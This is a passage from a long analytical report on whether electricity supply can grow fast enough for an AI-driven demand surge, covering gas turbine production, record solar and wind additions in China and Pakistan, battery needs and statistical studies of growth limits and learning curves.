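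GE Vernova's current rate of 20 GW a year is less than half of what GE shipped at the peak of the previous boom. The number of turbines has fallen even further, from some 300 around 2002 to roughly 75 large turbines now, at about 270 MW each. The United States alone installed about 47 GW of gas turbines in 2002, if two thirds of the new capacity was in combined-cycle plants. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together now make about 35 GW a year for the whole world.

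Given this history, the shortage probably doesn't reflect a technical limit on how many turbines the world can make. GE Vernova's expansion plans also suggest this. The company is raising output mostly by installing new machines in its existing factories, about 325 machines by the middle of 2026, and Strazik says much of the increase to 30 GW will fit in the same buildings.

GE Vernova could also afford to expand faster. In December 2025 it planned to spend about $10 billion on investment and research across all its businesses from 2025 to 2028, and expected to have at least $22 billion of cash left over (GE Vernova, 2025). In October 2026 its board raised the limit on share buybacks from $10 billion to $20 billion. If the company saw no risk in the demand for turbines, it would probably have put more of that money into factories. An analyst at the bank BNP Paribas told Utility Dive that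 even the expansion to 30 GW depends on whether future orders become firm.

Strazik expects the 2030s to be an "even better decade" for the company than the 2020s, according to Asianet Newsable's *GEV Stock Gains After CEO Signals ‘Durable Demand’*. But he also said in the summer that he needed more time before he could say when customers would commit to turbines for 2032. Siemens Energy's shares fell in the autumn because investors feared stricter AI regulation in the United States, as cash.ch's *Siemens Energy will Tempo nach Rekordjahr hoch halten* reports, and Bruch responded by stressing that data centers are only part of its business.

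Manufacturers also profit from scarcity, so distrust of the forecasts may not fully explain their slow expansion. Three companies control most of the market and prices have risen by half in a year, which gives each company a reason to expand slowly even if it fully believes the forecasts. This incentive may not last if the shortage attracts competitors. South Korea's Doosan has entered the North American market, and Power Magazine's *Supply Chains* reports that Italy's Ansaldo is exploring a return to the US market.

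The case for a technical limit is much stronger over the next few years. A manufacturer cannot quickly replace the foundries and forges that closed or turned to other work, and it has to test a new supplier's parts before using them in a turbine. The workshop report lists shortages of people skilled in precision casting, coatings and repair, as well as scarce materials such as rhenium, hafnium and yttrium. The EPRI specialists think raw materials are generally available but expensive, so skilled work and specialized equipment are probably the tighter constraints.

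The comparison with 2002 also makes expansion look somewhat easier than it is. The largest turbines now run hotter and need more elaborate blades. Aircraft engine makers use many of the same foundries, and their orders slumped after the attacks of September 2001, which may have freed some casting capacity. Today the engine makers are busy and compete with turbine makers for that capacity.

But suppliers hesitate for the same reason as their customers. "Nobody is going to do that without a big market signal," EPRI's John Shingledecker said in EPRI Journal (2025) of building the world's largest forges, adding that it usually takes "a lot of checks" too. A new forging plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and its owner would need many years of orders to earn that back. The shortage of forgings is therefore a technical limit on turbine deliveries in 2028, but whether it lasts into the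 mid-2030s will depend largely on whether someone pays for more forges in the 2020s.

Large AI companies could change this by guaranteeing purchases for a decade or more, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did for the power stations in Ohio and Indiana. In one of the faster scenarios, Binder's first doubling requires 860 TWh in its first year. Generating that much would take about 123 GW of new gas plants at a capacity factor of 80%, twice what the United States added in 2002. If all of these were combined-cycle plants, they would need about 82 GW of gas turbines, or four years of GE Vernova's output at its present rate.

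## Solar and wind: the largest additions ever recorded

Buyers of gas turbines wait years for delivery, while solar factories can make far more panels than their customers want. In 2025 the world installed 647 GW of panels, and solar generation rose by 636 TWh. Only coal generation has ever grown more in a year, according to Fulghum and colleagues. It rose by 719 TWh in 2021, when demand recovered from the pandemic and existing plants ran harder.

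The table shows how much solar capacity and yearly generation the world and China have added. The additions from 2011 to 2014 fell between those in the first two rows. World capacity is the direct-current rating of the panels, while China reports the lower alternating-current rating. Most world figures before 2024 are approximate.

| Year | World, GW | World, TWh | China, GW | China, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
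| 2010 | 17 | 12 | 0.5 | under 1 |
| 2015 | 51 | 58 | 15 | 15 |
| 2016 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 27 |
| 2017 | 100 | 116 | 53 | 52 |
| 2018 | 104 | 130 | 44 | 59 |
| 2019 | 118 | 130 | 30 | 47 |
| 2020 | 145 | 155 | 49 | 37 |
| 2021 | 170 | 190 | 53 | 66 |
| 2022 | 240 | 280 | 87 | 100 |
| 2023 | 450 | 331 | 217 | 157 |
| 2024 | 582 | 479 | 277 | 255 |
| 2025 | 647 | 636 | 315 | 336 |
| 2026, January–October | – | – | 124 | – |

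China's total solar capacity reached 1,200 GW at the end of 2025, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Averaged over the year, its panels ran at a capacity factor of about 13%. At that rate, the panels added in 2025 would generate:

315 GW × 8.76 × 0.13 = 359 TWh per year

That is 3.4% of China's electricity supply, and slightly more than the 78 GW of coal plants opened that year would generate if they ran half the time. It is more electricity than France used in the early 1980s. France's reactors added a much larger share of national supply each year, but no country has added as much energy from one new source as China did with solar in 2025.

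### Why solar farms are quick to build

A solar cell is a thin slice of silicon that produces an electric current when light hits it. It needs no fuel, boiler or turbine. The main moving parts in a solar farm are the motors that tilt the panels toward the sun, and many farms don't have them. Factories join the cells into panels of around 600 watts, so 1 GW takes about 1.7 million nearly identical panels. On site, crews drive steel posts into the ground, bolt on the panels and run cables to inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current.

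A large solar farm often takes about a year to build, and a rooftop system takes a few days. Crews can build different parts of a solar farm at the same time, and each part can start generating as soon as it has a grid connection. A reactor generates nothing until it is complete, and extra workers can't do much to speed up steps that must be done in order.

Small systems also spread the work among many contractors. Large solar farms made up only 52% of the solar capacity China added in 2025, according to IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research program. Businesses installed another 34% and households 14%.

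### The rush of May 2025

Chinese solar farms used to sell their power at a fixed price. In February 2025 the government announced that projects finished from June onward would come under a less generous system, so developers hurried to connect theirs before then. They added 45 GW in April, 93 GW in May and only 14 GW in June, according to Patel (2026), in *Chart*.

The previous monthly record was 71 GW, set in December 2024. In May 2025 alone, China installed more solar capacity than any other country did in all of 2024 (IENE, *China Solar Additions Surge to Record in May Ahead of Deadline*, 2025). Lauri Myllyvirta of the Asia Society Policy Institute estimated the pace at almost 100 panels a second (Hawkins, *China breaks more records with surge in solar and wind power*, 2025).

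A full year at the May rate would add about 1,100 GW, enough to generate 12% of China's electricity, but the factories then running could not have supplied enough panels. The May additions were about 110 GW measured in direct current, while output figures in TaiyangNews' *CPIA* (2026) imply that Chinese factories made about 52 GW of panels a month in the first half of 2025, including exports. Developers must have used panels made in earlier months, and crews had probably been working on many of the projects since the winter.

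The first five months of 2025 are a better measure of how fast China can build solar in a surge. It added 198 GW, according to PV Tech's *China exceeds 92GW of new PV in May* (2025). A full year at that rate would add 475 GW, enough to raise national electricity supply by about 5%. But some of this solar would otherwise have been built later in the year, and additions fell to 7.4 GW in August.

### Why China's additions fell in 2026

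China added 110.8 GW of solar in the first nine months of 2026, down 54% from 240.3 GW a year earlier, according to pv magazine (2026). The 2025 rush exaggerates the fall, as Bernreuter Research's *Hidden positive trend behind the weak solar demand in China* (2026) argues. But it doesn't fully explain the fall, because the 2026 figure was also 31% below the roughly 161 GW added in the same months of 2024, when there was no such rush.

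Analysts mainly blame the new pricing system. The government now guarantees a "strike price" for a limited amount of renewable power, and other projects have to find their own buyers. So far strike prices have been far below the old tariffs, as Patel explains. David Fishman of the consultancy Lantau Group wrote on LinkedIn that developers and banks were still working out how to finance projects without the old guarantees.

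The timing supports this explanation, since additions collapsed in the first month under the new rules. But the reform also covers wind, and China added 7% more wind capacity in the first four months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to *China’s new PV installations plunge 51% year-on-year in January–April* (Xiao, 2026). Solar is probably more exposed to market prices because all the panels in a region produce most of their power around midday, which pushes down the price at that time.

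The pricing reform makes the grid's limited ability to absorb more solar power matter more to developers. Grid operators turned away an estimated 360 TWh of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026. The old tariff protected developers from some of the risk that a new farm's power would be worth little at noon. They now bear more of that risk, so a problem that had been building for years could suddenly reduce construction.

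Falling utilization is weaker evidence because the averages cover every type of plant. China's power plants ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power in 2025, 312 fewer than in 2024 (CGTN, 2026). They ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, down another 214 from a year earlier (WAM, 2026). A Chinese solar panel runs for the equivalent of only about 1,100 hours a year, so adding hundreds of gigawatts of panels lowers the average even if every older plant runs as before. Total capacity also grew by 16% in 2025, while demand grew by 5%. The falling average shows that China has more capacity than it needs, but not how much power its solar farms fail to sell.

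Construction has since partly recovered. China added about 52 GW of solar from July to October 2026, 27% more than in the same months of 2025. Its total for the year reached 123.7 GW by the end of October, according to pv magazine (2026), already above the 120 GW that Fishman had suggested for the whole year. From January 2025 through October 2026, a period that includes both the rush and the slump, China installed solar at an average rate of about 240 GW a year, 14% below the 2024 total.

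Solar additions in China have recovered from a fall before. China cut solar subsidies in May 2018, and yearly additions fell from 53 GW in 2017 to 30 GW in 2019, but by 2023 they had reached 217 GW. A recovery may be harder this time because solar now supplies 11% of China's electricity, up from about 4% in 2019, so there is much more midday power to use.

China's government does not seem to expect another year like 2025. Its target for 2030 is at least 2,800 GW of solar and wind, according to Carbon Brief's *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?*. Reaching that from 1,840 GW at the end of 2025 would take about 190 GW a year, less than half of what China added in 2025. But the target is a minimum, and China passed its previous target for 2030 six years early.

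### Idle factories

The world's factories can make roughly 1,100 GW of solar panels a year or more, and over 80% of that capacity is in China. The 647 GW installed in 2025 equals less than 60% of global capacity. TaiyangNews reports that Chinese factories made only 201 GW of panels in the first half of 2026, down 35% from a year earlier. They therefore ran at less than half of capacity. Output fell less than installations in China did because exports held up.

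An analyst quoted by the chamber of commerce BCCCI (2025) expects the oversupply from advanced factories built between 2022 and 2024 to last until 2030. Manufacturers can expand quickly when they expect large profits, and this time they expanded too much.

If the world's solar factories ran at full capacity for a year and customers installed all 1,100 GW of panels, those panels would generate about 1,060 TWh a year at the world average capacity factor. That is 3.3% of the world's electricity, compared with the 2.0% that solar added in 2025. Binder's first doubling would require roughly 600 GW of panels in the United States in its first year, which existing factories could make in about seven months. Reactor builders and turbine makers could not supply equipment for anything close to that. Doubling world supply in one year is still far out of reach, because it would require 33,000 GW of panels,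 which existing factories would take thirty years to make.

Solar power's recent growth therefore depends less on factory capacity than on whether buyers can connect the panels, use the power when it is generated and earn enough from it. The IEA expects solar generation to grow by just over 600 TWh a year through 2030, about the same as in 2025, even though factories could support considerably more.

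### Pakistan and other fast adopters

Solar's share of Pakistan's electricity rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 18.8% in 2025, according to Fulghum and colleagues. In 2025 alone, solar generation rose by 85%, or 17 TWh, which is almost 9% of the country's electricity supply. This is one of the few solar expansions comparable to the French nuclear program, although France's best single year added 17%.

Households and businesses in Pakistan bought cheap Chinese solar panels largely to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. Many did not need a new grid connection, so they skipped one of the slowest steps. Official statistics often miss small systems, so the solar figures are partly estimates. Some of the panels also replaced grid power instead of adding to total supply. Pakistan imported its panels, but with so many panel factories idle, a larger country could do the same without waiting for new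 factories to be built.

Hungary and Chile both got less than 10% of their electricity from solar in 2020, and by 2025 they got 27% and 25%. In larger systems, solar has added smaller shares. American solar generation grew by 85 TWh in 2025, or 1.9% of supply. American reactors added about the same share each year when nuclear generation was growing fastest.

Solar supplied about a quarter of Hungary's electricity over the year, but 91% of its generation at 1 p.m. on an average day in June 2025. Hungary would have to export, store or waste most of the power from additional panels.

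### Wind

Wind power has grown more slowly than solar, but it kept growing in China through 2026. World figures before 2025 are approximate, except for the energy added in 2021 and 2024.

| Year | World, GW | World, TWh | China, GW | China, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 39 | 70 | 19 | 18 |
| 2015 | 65 | 120 | 33 | 33 |
| 2020 | 110 | 170 | 72 | 61 |
| 2021 | 94 | 265 | 48 | 189 |
| 2023 | 115 | 210 | 76 | 123 |
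| 2024 | 115 | 190 | 80 | 111 |
| 2025 | 167 | 205 | 119 | 138 |
| 2026, January–October | – | – | about 70 | – |

The 119 GW of wind capacity that China added in 2025 would generate about 229 TWh a year at a capacity factor of 22%, or 2.2% of the country's electricity supply. China connected 26 GW in May 2025 alone, about 5,300 turbines. In the first ten months of 2026 it added roughly as much as in the same months of 2025, when it added 70 GW according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025).

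A wind turbine generates thousands of times as much electricity as a solar panel, but it has blades, bearings and often a gearbox, and it needs a deep foundation and a very large crane. Wind farms are therefore harder to split into small jobs. Their output also varies with the weather from year to year. European Union countries added 15 GW of wind capacity in 2025, but their wind generation fell by 12 TWh because wind speeds were low.

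China's combined wind and solar generation rose by 474 TWh in 2025, equal to 4.5% of national supply. This is probably the largest expansion of new power sources by any country in one year, but 4.5% is less than a quarter of the 19% annual growth in Binder's first doubling.

### Panels and batteries for a constant load

AI data centers run day and night, so one that relied on solar power would need batteries. Suppose a 1 GW data center always runs at full power and stands in a sunny desert, where panels reach a capacity factor of 25%. It uses 24 GWh a day. On an average day, the panels supply it directly for about eight hours and batteries supply it for the other sixteen. Batteries return about 90% of the energy that goes into them, so:

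energy needed to charge the batteries = 16 ÷ 0.9 = 17.8 GWh

total solar energy needed = 8 + 17.8 = 25.8 GWh per day

output of 1 GW of panels = 24 × 0.25 = 6 GWh per day

panels needed = 25.8 ÷ 6 = 4.3 GW

The data center would therefore need 4.3 GW of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometers, and batteries that can deliver 16 GWh. At $70 per kilowatt-hour, the 2025 price Ember gives, the battery packs would cost about $1.1 billion, not counting installation and other equipment. At the American average capacity factor of 16%, the data center would need 6.7 GW of panels instead.

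This covers only an average day. If winter output fell to two thirds of the average, the desert site would need about 6.5 GW of panels. Each day without useful sunshine would require another 24 GWh of stored energy, more than the overnight battery holds. A developer would probably find it cheaper to keep gas turbines or a grid connection for those days, which would bring back some of the delays that solar was supposed to avoid.

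Batteries are in shorter supply than panels. The world added about 250 GWh of battery storage in 2025, enough for about fifteen of these data centers. EPRI's forecast for American AI data centers implies about 9 GW of new demand a year. Supplying each year's new demand this way would take 39 GW of panels, or 6% of the solar capacity installed worldwide in 2025, and 144 GWh of batteries, or 58% of that year's additions. Battery installations grew by 46% in 2025, so this might be feasible within a few years if other buyers didn't need most of the batteries.

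Binder's first doubling would be much harder to supply in the same way. It adds 860 TWh in the first year, an average of 98 GW. If all of that demand were constant, supplying it would take nearly 1,600 GWh of batteries, more than six times what the world installed in 2025. Factories and data centers would need fewer batteries if they could do more of their work at midday, but their machines would then be idle for part of the night.

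## What statistical studies say about growth limits and learning

The fastest build-outs of each technology happened in countries of very different sizes, so the table shows each technology's average yearly rise in output over five years relative to the country's average total supply in those years. The figures are calculated from public generation statistics, and most are approximate. The first five rows show the fastest expansion, or close to the fastest, in any country that used at least 100 TWh a year. The last three show how much lower the figures for solar, nuclear and wind are in countries that use more than 1,000 TWh.

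| Technology | Country and period | Output added per year | Share of total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | China, 2002–2007 | 270 TWh | 11% |
| Nuclear | France, 1980–1985 | 33 TWh | 11% |
| Gas | United Kingdom, 1992–1997 | 20 TWh | 6% |
| Solar | Pakistan, 2020–2025 | 7 TWh | 4% |
| Wind | Netherlands, 2019–2024 | 4 TWh | 3.5% |
| Solar | China, 2020–2025 | 183 TWh | 2.0% |
| Nuclear | United States, 1983–1988 | 47 TWh | 1.9% |
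| Wind | China, 2020–2025 | 134 TWh | 1.5% |

A country that matched both the coal and nuclear records in the same years could have expanded its supply by about 22% a year, slightly more than the 19% in Binder's first doubling. No large country has come close to that rate, and the coal and nuclear programs would have competed for the same money, engineers and grid connections.

A five-year average evens out droughts and years with little wind, but it understates the current pace of a technology that is still accelerating. Chinese solar averaged 2.0% of supply over the five years to 2025 and reached 3.2% in 2025.

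### How an S-curve produces a maximum rate

Researchers who look for growth limits usually fit an S-curve to each country's record and read off the steepest point. The most common S-curve is the logistic function:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *y* is the technology's share of electricity supply in year *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the initial growth rate, and *t₀* is the year the technology reaches half its ceiling. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) explains that the formula comes from population biology, where the ceiling is the population an environment can sustain.

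The yearly addition is the slope of the curve, *ky*(1 − *y*/*L*). It is small at first because *y* is small, and small again near the end because little room remains below the ceiling. It peaks halfway up:

maximum yearly addition = kL / 4

Suppose solar has a ceiling of 40% of a country's supply and *k* is 0.25. Solar can then add at most 0.25 × 40 ÷ 4 = 2.5 percentage points a year. When solar supplies 4% of the country's electricity, it grows by about 22% a year but adds only 0.9 points. At 20% of supply, it grows by about 12% a year and adds the full 2.5 points. At 36%, it again adds 0.9 points. Going from 4% to 36% takes ln 81 ÷ *k*, or nearly 18 years.

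The slowdown occurs partly because power plants last a long time. With panels that last 30 years, the country in the example would eventually need to replace 40 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.3 points' worth a year. That is about half of what its suppliers delivered at the peak, so the other half of their capacity would have no domestic customers. *Beyond 2050* (Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy, 2025) models this for the whole world and finds that solar production could swing by 15% to 60% after the main build-out, because panels installed around the same time also wear out around the same time. Manufacturers who foresee such a slump have a good reason to build fewer factories, even if they could easily build more.

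In *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009), Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell found that new energy sources in the twentieth century grew about tenfold per decade, or 26% a year, until they supplied around 1% of the world's energy. Growth then became roughly linear. They thought this pattern would be hard to break because companies need years to build and debug the first plants, and owners replace only a few percent of existing plants each year.

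Solar has since broken this pattern. In 2025 it generated about 2,760 TWh, more than 1.5% of the world's energy supply, and still grew by 30%. One exception doesn't refute a pattern that held for several older technologies, but this one matters here because solar panels are made in factories and don't need the long trials that slowed down reactors and refineries.

### Limits estimated from national records

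*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted S-curves to records from the 60 largest electricity systems, which account for about 95% of the world's electricity. In a typical country, onshore wind at its fastest added 0.8% of total electricity supply a year (0.6% to 1.1% for the middle half of countries), and solar added 0.6% (0.4% to 0.9%).

Most of the countries with measurable growth had already passed the steepest point of their curve. The researchers write in the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* that this surprised them. The fastest countries were small, with Ireland reaching 2.6% for wind and Chile 1.8% for solar. Large countries rarely exceeded Britain's 1.5% for wind or Japan's 1.1% for solar.

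In the same study, latecomers didn't reach higher maximum growth rates, contrary to the common idea that they grow faster because they can buy better and cheaper equipment. For solar, they may have been slower. The proposed explanation is that whatever delayed adoption, such as weak institutions or fossil fuel subsidies, also held back growth afterwards. Pakistan, where growth came late and was exceptionally fast, is a strong counterexample from after the study.

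In Chalmers University of Technology's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, Cherp suggested that there may be "natural limits" to how fast wind and solar can expand. A fitted maximum can't establish that, because it reflects everything that affected construction, including subsidies, demand, local opposition and the price of panels at the time.

The later study by Vinichenko and colleagues gives some reason to think that the motive for building a technology affects its growth more than the nature of the technology does. Nuclear power was the most expensive and complex of the three technologies they compared, yet it grew fastest relative to supply, reaching 3.0% a year across Western Europe in the 1980s. They expected the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine to serve as a natural experiment, because it gave rich countries a similar motive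 to build wind and solar. The European Commission's plan implied wind growth of 2.6% of supply a year until 2030. In 2025 the European Union added 15 GW of wind, enough for only about 1% of its supply. So, at least in the first few years, a crisis and an official plan were not enough to make wind grow as fast as nuclear did in the 1980s.

In *Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (2013), Charlie Wilson and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the total capacity of past energy technologies and compared how far each one grew with how long it took. Technologies that grew more took longer, in a fairly regular way. In the climate scenarios they checked, low-carbon power grew less than this historical pattern would suggest for the time it took. Cherp and colleagues, by contrast, found that many scenarios exceed the fastest growth in any large country.

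The two results conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Wilson and colleagues measured growth in capacity over a technology's whole life, including the many decades that some scenarios allow, while Cherp and colleagues measured growth in the steepest few years as a share of electricity supply. The second measure is much more useful for a scenario that needs a lot of electricity within five years.

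Both approaches mostly describe growth under ordinary conditions. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) also covers emergencies. It examines how fast the world could expand electrolyzers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. If electrolyzers grow as fast as wind and solar did, green hydrogen will probably supply less than 1% of the European Union's final energy until 2030. Growth could be much faster if it matched the paper's examples of emergency deployment, such as American arms production in the Second World War.

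Emergency growth rates for a manufactured product are a doubtful guide to how fast electricity supply can grow. American industrial output more than doubled between 1939 and 1944, while electric utilities raised generation by nearly 80%, mostly by running existing plants harder. A program to power AI could perhaps expand production of solar panels or batteries as fast as wartime aircraft production grew, but still have to wait for sites and grid connections.

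### Growth in pulses

Ausubel and Marchetti (1997), in *Elektron*, describe the history of American electricity as two S-curves, one on top of the other, since a single curve fits it badly. The first pulse of growth in generating capacity was centered on 1923 and leveled off at about 35 GW. The second was centered on 1971 and added about 730 GW, for a ceiling of 765 GW. The voltage of the largest power lines rose in two pulses at nearly the same times. Ausubel and Marchetti think society needs a few decades to absorb each expansion, and that the limit may be social rather than technical or economic.

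The two-pulse model produced one impressive forecast. In 1978, federal officials expected American electricity use to reach 4,142 TWh in 1990, 48% more than the actual figure of 2,807 TWh. Using only data up to 1977, the model gives a ceiling of 2,920 TWh, close to the 2,883 TWh that utilities generated in 1993.

But utilities passed that ceiling in the mid-1990s, and by 2004 the country's net generation, including other producers, was about 3,970 TWh, according to the Energy Information Administration. Capacity is now nearly 1,300 GW. Ausubel and Marchetti expected a third pulse eventually, so a defender of the theory could say it came early, which makes the theory hard to test. If a new pulse can begin at any time, a ceiling fitted to the old one is little help in predicting how fast an economy could build once it has a new reason to, such as AI.

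### How well the fitted curves predict

Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Take two countries where solar supplies 1% of electricity and *k* is 0.25, one with a ceiling of 20% and the other with a ceiling of 60%:

| | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Share after 5 years | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Share after 20 years | 18% | 43% |
| Maximum yearly addition | 1.25 points | 3.75 points |

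One country will eventually build three times as fast as the other, but after five years a cloudy summer or a change in how statisticians count rooftop panels could hide the difference between them.

*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Cherp's study, shows how serious this problem is by using data up to 2015 to forecast solar's share of world electricity in 2023. The logistic curve gave 1.5% and an exponential curve gave 12%, while the actual share was 5.3%. For onshore wind, they gave 5% and 13%, and the actual share was 7%.

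Statistical studies find that estimates of a growth curve's ceiling change a lot as new data arrive, while estimates of its maximum slope are fairly stable. They also find that growth in many countries comes in pulses, often after a change of policy. A curve fitted after the first pulse wrongly shows a market near saturation. In Australia, China, Greece and the Netherlands, wind or solar grew faster after the first peak than before it.

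They built their own model, PROLONG, to allow for this. It simulates 13,000 imaginary worlds of 150 countries, each with one or two pulses of growth, and uses machine learning to find how early national records relate to the eventual global curve. With data up to 2015, its central forecast for solar in 2023 was 4.8%, much closer to the actual figure than the forecast from either simple curve.

PROLONG's forecasts for the next few years already look too low. Its central forecast is that solar will supply 12.3% of world electricity in 2030, with a one-in-four chance of more than 14.8%. Solar reached about 8.7% in 2025, up 1.8 points in a year. If solar generation keeps growing by 600 TWh a year, as the IEA expects, while world electricity supply grows by 3.6% a year, solar's share will reach about 15% in 2030. Jakhmola and colleagues warn that forecasts based on actual projects tend to be more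 accurate than theirs over periods of less than five years.

Le Bihan and colleagues note that the IEA's past scenarios consistently underestimated solar power's exponential growth. The official 1978 forecast of American demand, by contrast, was far too high. In both cases forecasters seem to have trusted recent experience too much, expecting expensive solar panels to remain a niche product and demand to keep growing fast.

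*The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) examined several S-curve models and found cases of overfitting, selective use of data and ad hoc assumptions. An S-curve is flexible enough to fit almost any smooth record, so a good fit is weak evidence that its forecast will be accurate. Forecasters should have to show that their method would have worked in the past, using only the data available then.

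Vinichenko and colleagues did run such a test, using data up to 1974 for nuclear, 2005 for wind and 2015 for solar. The range of national maximums correctly bounded growth across Asia, Europe and the world in 2021, although European nuclear power had briefly exceeded it in the 1980s. The result is reasonable, but the exception is the fastest build-out in their sample. Because the method failed when countries made an unusual effort, it isn't much help in judging a scenario that assumes such an effort.

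### China in 2025 against the estimated limits

China is now a harder test of these growth limits because it has the world's largest electricity system, which should be among the slowest to grow in percentage terms. In 2021, Cherp and colleagues found no large country where solar had added much more than 1.1% of electricity supply a year. In China, it added 3.2% in 2025. A quarter of the scenarios compatible with 1.5°C of warming needed solar to add more than 3.3% of supply a year worldwide, a rate that was three times that of the fastest large country in 2021 and that China has now nearly matched for one year.

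The newer study did only slightly better. Jakhmola and colleagues estimate that meeting the goal of tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030 would require every major region to raise solar's share of its electricity by more than 2.7 percentage points a year, faster than China's record in 2024. China's share then rose by about 2.8 points in 2025. They also cap growth in any region at 3 points a year, based on past experience with large systems.

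China's sharp slowdown in 2026 followed a change in pricing rules, which partly supports the model's view that policy drives growth in pulses. China's five-year average of 2.0% is also a fairer comparison with a fitted maximum than its best year.

Even so, the estimated limit for large countries held for only about four years. It was based on how fast those countries had built solar power when panels cost more and factories made fewer of them. A limit that changes with the price of equipment depends on how that price changes as production grows.

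### Learning curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published a study of how aircraft became cheaper as factories built more of them. In the pattern now called Wright's law, the cost of each unit falls by a fixed percentage whenever the total number ever built doubles. If *C₁* is the cost of the first unit and *x* is cumulative production, then:

cost = C₁ × x^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

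Solar panels have had a learning rate of roughly 20%, which makes *b* about 0.32. Suppose a panel costs 10 cents per watt and the world has made 3,000 GW of panels so far. Doubling world electricity supply with solar alone would take another 33,000 GW. Cumulative production would rise twelvefold, which is about 3.6 doublings, so:

10 cents × 0.8^3.6 = 4.5 cents per watt

On this view, a very large build-out would make panels cheaper, which would offset part of its cost. The calculation leaves out shortages, which can raise prices for years even as production costs fall.

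*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses a simpler rule, a generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year from 1980, and by 2013 it was less than 1/2,000 of its 1956 price, adjusted for inflation. The price of coal had no long-term trend over 150 years, and the cost of American nuclear power doubled or tripled.

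They tested the rule on 53 technologies by pretending not to know the future and forecasting from each point in the past. In their model, each year's cost equals last year's cost plus a steady trend and a random shock, all in logarithms. Shocks accumulate, so forecasts get worse with time. In its basic form, the model gives the typical size of the error as:

error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

*K* is the typical yearly shock, τ is the forecast horizon in years, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated trend. For example, if a cost has fallen by 10% a year for 30 years, with shocks of about 15%, the forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost. There is about a one-in-three chance that the actual cost will fall outside the range of 21% to 64%. Farmer and Lafond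 also allow for shocks that tend to persist, which widens the range further.

For an AI scenario, it matters a great deal whether time or production drives costs down. Past solar data can't show which one does, because production grew steadily. If cumulative production rises by 40% a year and *b* is 0.32, Wright's law implies that costs fall by about 10% a year, as does the rule based on time. Their predictions differ only when production changes abruptly. In the one-year doubling above, costs would fall by 55% under Wright's law and by 10% under the time-based rule.

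Wars provide such abrupt changes. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer later studied American military production in the Second World War and attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing production, while the rest would have happened anyway. If the same split held for solar panels, an AI-driven build-out would make them substantially cheaper, though less so than Wright's law alone implies.

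*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applies statistically tested cost forecasts to the whole energy system. It argues that most energy models overestimated the cost of a transition because they underestimated how quickly renewables would improve and spread. That underestimate may explain much of why official solar forecasts were low. But the paper assumes a speed of deployment and calculates the cost, so it can't show how fast deployment could be.

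Cheaper panels would also do little to speed up construction if installation stayed slow and expensive, but *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that the other costs of a solar farm, such as mounting, wiring and labor, have fallen by 12% a year since 1990, as fast as the cost of panels. A country where these costs are unusually high takes about five to seven years to approach the world average. A country that began a crash program would therefore probably start with expensive crews and get better at the work over several years. The paper projects that wind costs will level off near $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar costs will fall to about $8 by 2050.

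### Rising reactor costs

The main evidence that building more of a technology can make it more expensive comes from nuclear power. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler called this "negative learning". EDF had not published the cost of each reactor, so he worked it out from the company's total yearly investment and its construction schedule. He estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first reactors and the last.

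In 2012 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, published EDF's construction costs by site, and the increase turned out to be much smaller. Fessenheim, the first Westinghouse-type plant EDF built in France, cost about €1,070 per kilowatt in 2010 money. Chooz B, the first plant with the last French design, cost €2,060, nearly twice as much. Civaux, which used the same design a little later, cost €1,370. The average for the whole fleet was about €1,250, 17% more than Fessenheim.

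*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2015), by Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque, uses the audited figures. Costs rose when EDF moved to larger reactors and new designs, but fell through ordinary learning when it repeated a design within a series. Of the two plants with the final design, the second cost a third less than the first. Grubler was right that French costs rose overall, but he overestimated the increase.

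In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States and more mildly in France, but fell in South Korea, which kept building a standard design. They concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power.

Critics, including Jonathan Koomey and Grubler, objected to the choice of measure. Lovering and colleagues used *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if builders could finish it in a night. It excludes interest, which is a large expense for a plant that takes ten years to build. The critics also distrusted the Korean figures, which came from the industry and had no independent audit. Overnight cost is a sensible measure of whether crews and suppliers became more efficient, but it leaves out the cost of delay,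 which matters at least as much for a fast build-out. The Korean result is encouraging, but it deserves less confidence than the audited French one.

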